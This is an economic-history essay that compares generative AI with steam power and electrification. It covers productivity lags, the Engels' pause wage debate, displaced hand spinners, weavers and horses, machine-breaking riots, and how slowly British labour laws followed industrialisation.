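| | Steam in Britain | Electric motors in US factories | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1712 (Newcomen), 1769 (Watt) | Around 1880 | 2017 |
| Commercial use | 1712 in mines | 1884 | 2020 to 2022 |
| Wide adoption | 1830 to 1870 | 1920s | Rapid among individuals, partial among businesses |
| Measured productivity gain | Small before 1830, largest 1850 to 1870 | 1919 to 1929 | Not yet clear |

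AI has no single date of invention. The table uses 2017, when Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but research on neural networks goes back to the 1940s.

Individuals adopted AI very quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users after about two months (Fang, Tao and Li, *Closer to Language than Steam*, 2025). According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, it had users in almost every country within days because the internet was already in place. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

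Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. Even the later figure includes firms that use AI for only one small task, along with those that have reorganized their business around it.

The national productivity figures are ambiguous. Frey cites a figure showing that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. He prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure rose only 0.2 percent over the year. The two numbers cover different periods, so the adjustment does not explain the whole gap between them. Output per hour grew 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which is ordinary by historical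 standards.

Spending on AI is much easier to find in the statistics. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, about 1 percent after ten years. That does not follow, because a rate of 1.3 percent for half a year adds only about 0.65 percent to GDP, and building data centres is not the same as getting more output from them. Britain's railways also added to growth through investment before they added much through efficiency.

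### Can AI do its own adapting?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their category of "normal" technology includes important ones such as electricity. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods, and from the adoption of those products. In their view, people and organisations have to change their habits, rules and structures before AI raises productivity, and better models do little to speed up these changes.

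They also argue that counts of users exaggerate how far AI has spread. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but mostly for short periods, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI makes the work done in those hours 25 percent more productive, productivity across the whole economy rises by about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Use has grown much since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the method is still the right way to estimate productivity gains from the number of users.

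Others think AI will remove much of the delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that companies would struggle to integrate early AI tools but would find it far easier to adopt an AI system that works like a remote employee. Such a system could learn a company's existing software and procedures, so the company would not have to reorganize first. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the program that connects it to a firm's records, drafting new procedures and answering the staff's questions.

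This difference from steam and electricity weakens the case for assuming another forty-year delay, most clearly for work that already happens on computers. Better software would only partly shorten some of the delays described in WIPO's report. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and solar power needed more than half a century to win a significant share of the market. Someone also has to decide who is responsible when an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, and a firm may be slow to settle that however good the agent is.

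New firms could shorten the delay even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about existing ones. A company that starts with AI agents has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory in the 1920s had no overhead shafts. The delay would then depend on how quickly such companies could win customers, which could take a few years in software and much longer in hospitals or construction.

### What "ten times faster" would mean

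Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. The comparison is older than generative AI. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2012 that China was urbanising and industrialising at ten times the speed of Britain. *No Ordinary Disruption* (2015), by three McKinsey consultants, applied the same multiple to the combined effect of technology, ageing, global trade and urbanisation in poorer countries. China's growth came partly from adopting technology that already existed, so it is weak evidence about how fast a new technology can spread.

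The claim gives quite different dates depending on which part of the Industrial Revolution one speeds up.

| British interval | Length | Ten times faster | Date, counting from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's patent to steam's first sizeable gains (1769–1830) | 61 years | 6 years | 2029 |
| Watt's patent to the start of steam's peak (1769–1850) | 81 years | 8 years | 2031 |
| The whole Industrial Revolution (1760–1870) | 110 years | 11 years | 2033 |
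| Newcomen's engine to the start of steam's peak (1712–1850) | 138 years | 14 years | 2036 |

Counting from the transformer instead would make each date about five years earlier, so the first sizeable gains would already be overdue.

If steam's contribution to British productivity between 1760 and 1910 had come in 15 years instead of 150, it would have added about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, too little to produce explosive growth. On the figures Crafts uses, computers, software and telecommunications added about 1.8 points a year in the United States between 1996 and 2001. His method probably understates steam's effect on Britain, but for AI to produce the 20 or 30 percent growth that some forecast, its effect would have to be far larger than steam's as well as faster.

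## Why wages lagged behind output in early industrial Britain

When productivity began to rise in Britain, most workers' pay was slow to follow. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who had described workers' poverty in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices, rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

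Frey and other economists have treated the lag in wages as a warning about AI. The strength of that warning depends on how far wages actually lagged and why.

### How much wages rose

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein's real wages | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
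| Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly incomes | 35% |
| Clark's real wages | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, on newer national income figures | 38% |

Feinstein's figures show a pause of about sixty years, while Clark's show wages rising more than output over the period as a whole, and so no pause. The two sets of figures differ mainly in their price indexes. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a new index from what he considered the best parts of both, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. Most economic historians have sided with the lower wage estimates.

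*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) uses annual pay, whereas earlier researchers had multiplied daily wages by an assumed 250 days of work a year. It draws on 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, and adds the value of their board and lodging. These incomes kept much closer to national income per person, which makes the pause in wage growth look milder.

But much of the gain came from working more days. Dividing the yearly incomes by daily wages gives the number of days a man had to work to earn them, which rose from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. If a man earns 10 percent more because he works 10 percent more days, his daily pay has not risen. The calculation assumes that men earned about the same over a year whether employers hired them by the day or by the year. Court records support the figure for the Industrial Revolution,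 as they give a working year of up to 330 days.

National averages also hide a regional split. Crafts and Mills (2020) point out in *The Race Between Population and Technology* that wages stagnated in the south of England but grew significantly in the north, where most of the new industry was. This is the opposite of what one would expect if machines were the main cause of the pause in wage growth.

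### Paid in cloth, spent on bread

Wages can lag behind output even if employers keep none of the difference. Suppose a spinner earns 100 pence a week and spends it all on bread. New machinery lets the spinner make twice as much yarn, but the price of yarn halves. Output per worker has doubled, but the mill takes in no more money and the spinner's wage buys no more bread, so the whole gain has gone to people who buy yarn.

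British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, and between 1801 and 1840 export prices fell by almost half relative to import prices. Crafts therefore measures wages twice, against the prices of what workers bought and against the prices of everything Britain produced.

| Growth per year | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.92% |
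| Wages, in what workers bought | 0.30% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| Wages, in what Britain produced | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.99% |

The second wage measure is the right one for calculating labour's share of national income because it uses the same prices as output. Wages on this measure grew more slowly than output before 1800 and faster afterwards, so labour's share fell from 61 percent in 1770 to 56 percent in 1800, then recovered to 59 percent by 1840. Allen's 2009 data instead show the share falling from 56 to 49 percent between 1800 and 1840.

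Allen checked his result using current prices, which avoids the mismatch, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But his later estimates, from tables of families and incomes by social class that contemporaries drew up, put it at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts's view that workers kept roughly the same share after 1800 now looks more likely. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but almost all of the increase came from landowners' share, which fell from 22 to 8.5 percent.

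### Health, height and family work

Wages leave out much of what made life better or worse. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* gives life expectancy at birth by type of place.

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

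Life expectancy rose in every kind of place but hardly changed for the country as a whole, because so many people moved to towns, where lives were shorter. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. A family that left a village for a large town might earn more, but its children could expect to live about eleven years less. Econlib cites research by John Brown which found that much of the rise in real wages in factory districts could be compensation for poor living and working conditions. It also reports Mokyr's observation that tea and sugar consumption per head did not rise, as it probably would have if most people had been getting richer.

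Height reflects nutrition and illness in childhood. According to UnHerd, average heights fell to one of their lowest levels ever, and in 1790 rich boys were more than five inches taller than poor ones. That gap shows how deprived poor children were, but factories had affected few of them by 1790.

Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that before the nineteenth century, an unskilled man's income could not support a wife and three children at what Allen calls a respectable standard, so wives and children had to earn too. Family income is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it could rise when children went to work in a mill.

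### Did profits take the gains?

Allen argues that new technology raised profits first and wages only later. Suppose ten workers each tend one machine, and a new method lets each of them tend two. Five workers can now run all ten machines, so the ten compete for the work, which pushes wages down, and the owners of the machines collect the gain. Once the owners have built ten more machines, they need all ten workers again, and output has doubled.

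In Allen's model, Britain was short of capital because workers and capital were very hard to substitute for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. Much of the capital was housing and infrastructure for growing towns, and each new job needed a certain amount of it. Capital owners saved about 20 percent of their income, landowners about 14 percent and workers, on average, nothing. The country therefore saved more as income shifted towards profits, and investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

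The model reproduces the timing of the pause well. However, it is not evidence that labour's share fell, because Allen chose its parameters to make the share fall from 68 percent in 1770 to 58 percent in 1860. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared.

### Did population growth hold wages down?

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant wages in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries to rapid population growth, which left less land for each worker. They contrast this with the common view that capital owners took most of the gains.

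Crafts and Mills estimate that the English population could grow by 0.4 percent a year without lowering wages before 1760, and by 1.5 percent a year after that. Actual population growth reached 1.5 percent at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, as people married younger and fewer died of smallpox and typhus. They estimate that without these demographic changes, real wages would have grown 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15 percent, and so would have almost doubled rather than rising by about 9 percent.

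The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. In Allen's model, real wages rise by only 46 percent over those sixty years even with no population growth. Crafts and Mills leave out any effect of population on invention, and describe their simulations as reference scenarios rather than confident predictions. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues may also give land too much weight. It implies that landowners received 54 percent of income in 1760, against Crafts's estimate of 22 percent in 1770. If their formula is applied with Crafts's income shares, doubling the population lowers wages by about 17 percent instead of 38, although the fall would be larger if land was hard to replace.

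### War, harvests and expensive food

Other historians blame particular events. Bad harvests and the wars with France made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen considers these influences secondary because his model reproduces the pause without them. But Humphries and Weisdorf find that the biggest setback to the long rise in men's incomes came during the French wars of 1792 to 1802.

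The war cannot explain the 1820s, when output per worker rose about 8 percent but wages rose only 2 percent relative to workers' cost of living. The Corn Laws might explain this gap. But if their repeal had been the main reason wages rose in the 1840s, wages should have risen faster relative to workers' cost of living than relative to prices in general. In Crafts's data, both measures rose by about the same amount, 17 and 18 percent.

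### Telling the explanations apart

| If the main cause was | Output per worker | Labour's share of income | What wages bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits taking the gains | Pulls ahead of wages | Falls | Less than output per worker would suggest |
| Population growth | Slows along with wages | Roughly steady | Less, because each worker produces less |
| Expensive food | Hardly affected | Roughly steady | Less food, but not fewer goods in general |

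Population growth alone is a good explanation for slow wage growth, but it doesn't explain well why wages lagged behind output, because in the Malthusian model it holds back both. Profits could explain the gap before 1800, when labour's share of income fell. Between 1800 and 1830, the gap came mostly from the difference between the prices of what workers made and what they bought. This timing makes the pause harder to use as a precedent for AI, because labour's share fell when steam engines were still rare and recovered as they spread.

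Better evidence on labour's share of income would help most in explaining why wages lagged, especially firms' accounts showing wages and profits in the same years. Comparing districts with similar industries but different rates of population growth would also help, if researchers could account for migration to high-wage districts.

### AI workers as a population boom

If Allen is right, AI could also make wages lag behind output by raising workers' productivity faster than firms can build the equipment and offices those workers need. The lag would end when investment caught up, which should happen sooner than it did in Britain if a country invests more than 11 percent of its output.

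If population growth held wages down in Britain, the direct parallel with AI fails, because the populations of rich countries now grow slowly. But companies can add workers by copying AI. Allen argues that in Britain, faster technical progress of the kind he describes acted like faster population growth. The comparison is even closer for AI that can do a person's whole job.

On the hypothetical farm, four people work 100 acres, and the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is 1. Each AI farmhand does the work of one person.

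| | Harvest (bushels) | Harvest per person | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, 100 acres | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| Twelve more people | 2,000 | 125 | 62.5 |
| Twelve AI hands instead | 2,000 | 500 | 62.5 |
| Twelve AI hands and 300 more acres | 4,000 | 1,000 | 125 |

Twelve AI workers would lower the wage as much as twelve human newcomers, because the wage depends on the amount of land per worker, human or AI. But the AI workers would double the harvest per person instead of halving it. Human newcomers eat and collect wages, while the AI workers' pay goes to their owners. AI workers could therefore create a wide gap between output and wages, which British population growth could not do by itself.

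In the last row the wage does not fall, because land has grown as fast as the workforce. AI workers lower wages only if something they work with stays fixed or grows more slowly than they do. In a modern economy, most of what workers work with is capital, which people can build. If capital has an output elasticity of 0.35, doubling the workforce with the same capital lowers wages by 22 percent, but doubling both leaves wages unchanged.

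Natural resources are harder to expand. If they account for 5 percent of income and all other inputs grow a hundredfold, wages fall by about 21 percent, or more if resources are hard to replace. A 26 percent rise in productivity would offset the 21 percent fall.

Wages also depend on how fast the workforce grows. A population growing at 1.5 percent a year takes 47 years to double, while on Trammell and Korinek's figures the computing capacity for AI researchers has doubled about every ten months. Factories and power stations take years to build, so wages could fall for a while even if no input were permanently fixed.

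### Why wages rose after 1840, and whether they would again

Optimists argue that the pause was a short delay before a large and lasting improvement. On Allen's figures, a British worker's pay in 1900 bought two and a half times as much as in 1780. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, finds that building workers' real wages had no upward trend in the six centuries before 1800. Koyama (2026), in *More on Degrowth*, argues that the high wages after the Black Death were the exception and that pre-industrial living standards were generally low. Crafts and Mills add that without faster technical progress, such rapid population growth would have been catastrophic for wages. All this is compatible with a long wait for workers, since someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840.

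Around the middle of the century, capital caught up with technology, as Allen describes, and new kinds of work appeared. Kishtainy argues that jobs such as engineer and telephone operator did more to raise wages in the later nineteenth and twentieth centuries than new jobs had before. The process had begun earlier, since on Crafts's figures lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Slower growth in the number of workers is a less convincing explanation for the rise in wages. Allen notes that the population grew as fast after 1860 as in the first half of the century, although many people emigrated. Cheap American grain helped after 1870, but wages were already rising by then.

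Capital accumulation would raise wages much less if AI could replace labour. A Victorian mill owner who bought more looms had to find people to run them. With AI, the owner could buy machine workers too, so investment could keep wages from falling without raising them. New tasks would raise wages only where machines could not do them or customers wanted a person to. Slower population growth would make little difference if companies could add AI workers instead.

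Two causes of rising real wages would remain: technology that makes every input more productive, including people, and cheaper goods, provided workers spend a lot on those goods. The cloth British workers made became cheap, but they spent much of their pay on food, which stayed expensive. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free while rents rise, workers who spend half their pay on housing could be in much the same position.

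## Landowners, hand weavers and horses as precedents for human workers

Average wages are a poor guide to what happens to people whose particular contribution to production loses its value. Landowners, hand spinners and weavers, and working horses all suffered this loss, with very different results. Landowners had an asset they could let, sell or leave to their children, spinners and weavers had a skill, and horses owned nothing and could not retrain.

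### Landowners: a smaller share of a larger income

Land's share of English income fell unevenly. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, uses rents on charity-owned land and finds that income shifted rapidly from wages towards landowners around 1600 and again around 1800. The lasting decline came later. Crafts finds that land's share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent of national income between 1770 and 1860.

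Landowners' real income rose by at least a quarter over those ninety years, even though their share of national income fell. National income had to grow about 2.6-fold (22 divided by 8.5) to offset the smaller share. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker rose by about 64 percent, and the population more than doubled, so output more than tripled. Rent also fell as a share of the value of farm produce, from between a quarter and two-fifths in earlier times to about a fifth early in the nineteenth century, but harvests had grown so much that landlords still received more.

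The same arithmetic applies to wages. Labour receives about 53 percent of US output. If that share fell to 20 percent, output would have to grow to 2.65 times its current level to keep total pay steady. That would take about 10 years at 10 percent annual growth and about 49 years at 2 percent.

Rents held up partly because people still needed farmland for food and the Corn Laws limited competition from foreign grain. Robert Peel's government repealed these laws in 1846, although about two-thirds of his party's MPs voted against him. Rents did not collapse after the repeal, because grain was still expensive to ship and the growing towns bought more meat and milk. Landowners' serious losses began in the 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. Wheat prices roughly halved by the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell by about a quarter on average, and by more in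 the wheat counties of the east.

Landowners' share of income fell for at least two generations before their rents fell. Workers' share could likewise fall before their wages do if AI first takes over some kinds of work and only later the rest.

Landowners lost political power too. Parliament extended the vote in stages and raised death duties on land in 1894. In 1911 it ended the House of Lords' power to veto budgets and left the Lords able only to delay most other laws.

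The rich as a group still did well. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimated that the top 5 percent of English households held 73 percent of all wealth in 1670 and 74 percent in 1875, although land made up a much smaller part of national wealth by then. Landowners could sell fields and buy railway shares, collect royalties on coal, or build houses. The Grosvenor family, who owned much of Mayfair, became far richer. A nurse or a programmer cannot sell the next thirty years of their labour and invest the proceeds, so the landowners' experience is much less reassuring for workers than it first looks.

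### Hand spinners: half a century without enough work

Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun yarn by hand. Nearly all were women, along with some children, and they fitted spinning around farm work. More than 2,500 pay records in Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019) show that spinners barely earned enough to support themselves, but for many families their pay was a valuable second income.

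Nobody kept unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared surveys from the period. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere, including spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834, a government inquiry into poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34 percent of them, women had little or irregular work, and in 14 percent they had none. Of the places in both sources, more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in 1834.

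Spinning mills created few jobs, and these went to different people from the hand spinners who lost work. Humphries and Schneider (2018) estimate in *Stranded spinsters* that factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had typically earned. But most hand spinners lived far from the mills. In 1851 less than 1 percent of the population held the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the national government did nothing. Families came to depend on husbands' wages before those wages were high enough to support them.

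*Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the effects from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, which is longer than most working lives. It is harder to determine how much of the unemployment was caused by machines, because farms also needed fewer workers in those decades. The best evidence of a connection is that in 1834 several parishes brought up the loss of spinning without being asked.

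### Handloom weavers: pay fell before jobs did

The spinning machines that had put women out of work benefited many men, because machine-spun yarn made weavers scarce. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had stayed the same relative to a building labourer's.

Hand weavers' high pay also made it worthwhile to replace them. In 1802 William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom. It averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. But mill owners could run it for longer hours, hire women to operate it at lower wages, and use another new machine to prepare the yarn. Allen estimates that the loom therefore needed only 33 passes a minute to undercut hand weavers. If weavers had earned only as much relative to labourers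 as they did before the boom, it would have needed about 70, a speed that looms did not reach until around 1820. Irish linen supports his argument. Mill owners in Ulster could have bought power looms in the 1840s, but they kept employing poorly paid hand weavers until wages rose after the Famine.

| Year | Handloom weavers of cotton | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
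| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Adjusted for prices, their pay had fallen by more than half by 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820.

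Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this collapse mainly to the power loom. The table makes that doubtful for the early years, because in 1820 power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth and the number of hand weavers was still rising. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and the 56,000 weavers who joined the trade after 1806 probably caused much of the early fall in pay. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. Similarly, if AI lets more people do a job that used to take years of training, pay in that job could fall long before AI can do the job alone.

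The hand weavers had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820, paid them about 124 pence a week, and were not growing fast enough to absorb the weavers. Other workers did much better over time, and by the middle of the century Lancashire building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this opinion in a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy*.

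A simple example illustrates his new argument. A farmer spends £1,000 a year on wages, and the workers grow food worth £1,100, for a profit of £100. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead, and the others grow food worth £550. The farmer spends his usual £100 on himself, which leaves £450 for next year's wages. If the machine and the smaller workforce then earn him £100 a year, he is no worse off, but he pays less than half as much in wages as before.

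Ricardo thought that higher profits could later lead to more saving and more jobs, so he was not predicting permanent unemployment. But he also wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress changed his mind. He had rejected much the same argument in 1817, then entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief. The timing fits, but they know of no document in which he gives this reason.

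### Machine breaking and the riots of 1830

Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Some attacked machines instead. The Luddites began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The knitting frame was more than two centuries old, and many Luddites objected less to the frame itself than to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings with untrained workers. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, Luddites attacked newer machines that finished or wove cloth. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops to stop the attacks.

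The largest wave of unrest came in the countryside. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of the husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents. These became known as the Swing riots, after the fictitious Captain Swing, and led to 252 death sentences.

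In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines were a cause of the riots. They located the machines using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort this comparison. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and, after 1830, more riots, but they had not had more unrest before then. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

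The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.4 additional riots per recorded machine, compared with 0.4 from the simple comparison. At 6.4 each, the roughly 600 recorded machines would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. This is probably because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one.

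The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. If the same holds for AI, the risk of unrest depends on how easily displaced workers can find other jobs, as well as on how many are displaced. The riots may also have delayed mechanisation. In an earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas.

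### Horses and the cost of their keep

Early machines increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but horses still carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. According to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901. By 1924, after motor vehicles had spread, it had fewer than 2 million. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and fell to about 3 million by 1960.

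The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that the role of human workers in production would shrink, as the role of horses had when farmers bought tractors. The common reply that machines have always created new jobs for people does not show that they will keep doing so, because someone could have said the same of horses in 1900, after a century of steam engines.

Clark explains that there was always some rate of pay at which horses could compete with engines, but it did not cover their feed, so finding other work did not save them. If a van does a horse's work for £25 a year and the horse eats £30 worth of oats in that time, the owner sells the horse. For people, the equivalent would be an AI system that does their job for less than the cost of food and housing. This could happen in Korinek's third age, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

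Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Suppose US output doubled while labour's share of income fell from 53 to 20 percent. Total wages would fall by a quarter, but income from property would more than triple. A household with an average mix of the two would have twice the income, while one that lived entirely on wages would lose a quarter of its income. People would therefore be protected only if they owned enough property before their wages fell, or if governments redistributed some of the gains.

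People can also vote, which most weavers could not do. This is the most important difference from both the weavers and the horses, because people can vote to tax the owners of AI. Political power does not guarantee success, since landowners dominated Parliament in 1846 and still lost the Corn Laws. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers also need bargaining power at work and new tasks that machines cannot do. According to a summary of their argument by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected.

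The reply that the economy needs well-paid workers as customers is weaker, because if wages fall, the owners of the machines receive the income instead and can spend it on luxuries or more machines. A sudden shift could cause a slump, but it would not force firms to pay people more than their work is worth.

### What data on AI and jobs would miss

The best-known sign so far that AI is displacing workers concerns the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll records from late 2022 to mid-2025. After controlling for changes affecting whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations largely kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

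This is almost the reverse of what happened to the hand weavers, whose pay fell while their numbers were still rising. One reason may be that merchants paid weavers by the piece and could lower the rate at any time, whereas modern firms rarely cut salaries but can stop hiring. Freelancers' situation is closer to that of the weavers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations on the website Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less.

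The decline among young workers may have other causes. Interest rates rose in 2022, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Controlling for firm-wide changes does not rule out a separate reason to hire fewer junior programmers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 percent. Beginners could still have had larger losses. All three studies use data from before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own.

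Counts of layoffs are even less informative. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States in 2025, and employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, or less than 5 percent. Some of those employers may have blamed AI because it sounded better than weak sales, and others may have replaced people with AI without saying so. Layoff counts also leave out the jobs that firms never create because of AI and the new jobs that AI creates. They would have missed almost all the hand spinners, because merchants didn't dismiss women who spun at home but stopped bringing them wool.

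Employment figures can look healthy until shortly before a collapse, as they would have for hand weavers in 1820 or horses in 1900. Comparing the cost of AI with human wages in each job would give an earlier warning.

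## How long laws and institutions took to adjust, and why they did

The national government did nothing for the hand spinners and little for the hand weavers. Parliament took more than a century to pass most of the laws that now protect British workers, too late to help either group.

| Problem | Officials or Parliament took it up | First national law | First law with working enforcement | Broad coverage | Total years |
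|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory labour | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 1878 | 94 |
| Public health | 1832 | 1848 | 1866 | 1875 | 43 |
| Schooling | 1816 | 1870 | 1880 | 1891 | 75 |
| Trade unions | 1824 | 1824 | 1871 | 1906 | 82 |
| The vote | 1785 | 1832 | 1872 | 1928 | 143 |
| Old-age support | 1893 | 1908 | 1909 | 1948 | 55 |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. The count for factory labour starts with an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill near Manchester, and the count for the vote starts with a reform bill that William Pitt failed to pass. The meaning of "working enforcement" also varies by row. It means compulsory attendance for schooling, legal protection of funds for unions, and the secret ballot for the vote, because without it landlords and employers could punish people for how they voted. Public health reform was the fastest, perhaps because cholera threatened voters as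 well as people who couldn't vote.

### Laws without inspectors

The first factory law, in 1802, limited the hours of textile-mill apprentices, many of them orphans. It relied on local magistrates to appoint unpaid visitors. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that magistrates in many counties had stopped appointing visitors, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. The elder Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the law, was one of the few who still registered. An Act of 1831 limited everyone under 18 to twelve hours a day but again had no procedures for enforcement, according to UK Parliament.

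An owner who gains £10 by breaking a law and faces a £20 fine has a financial reason to obey only if the chance of conviction is above one half. Without inspections, that chance is close to zero, so a larger fine makes little difference.

The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day. It also created four factory inspectors, according to The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*. The headings of UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* show that inspectors could hold hearings, and that they or a magistrate could jail people who refused to pay a fine. The inspectors also had to report every year, and their reports gave reformers evidence for stricter laws. Karl Marx quoted the reports at length in *Capital*.

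Even so, the inspectors soon complained that they could not check children's ages. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reports that doctors' certificates failed to keep younger children out of the mills. General registration of births began only in 1837, so a register could not show whether a child was nine until 1846. Inspectors also remained scarce. The school revision guide *Industry* counts 56 in 1885 for more than 110,000 workplaces, about one for every 2,000.

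### What Parliament did quickly

Parliament sometimes acted within years rather than decades. In 1834, two years after it gave the vote to many middle-class men, it passed a new Poor Law that made life harsher for people without work. Parishes had often topped up low wages or supported families at home. The new law aimed to help able-bodied people only inside workhouses, which separated husbands, wives and children, and to make life there worse than the poorest labourer's life outside.

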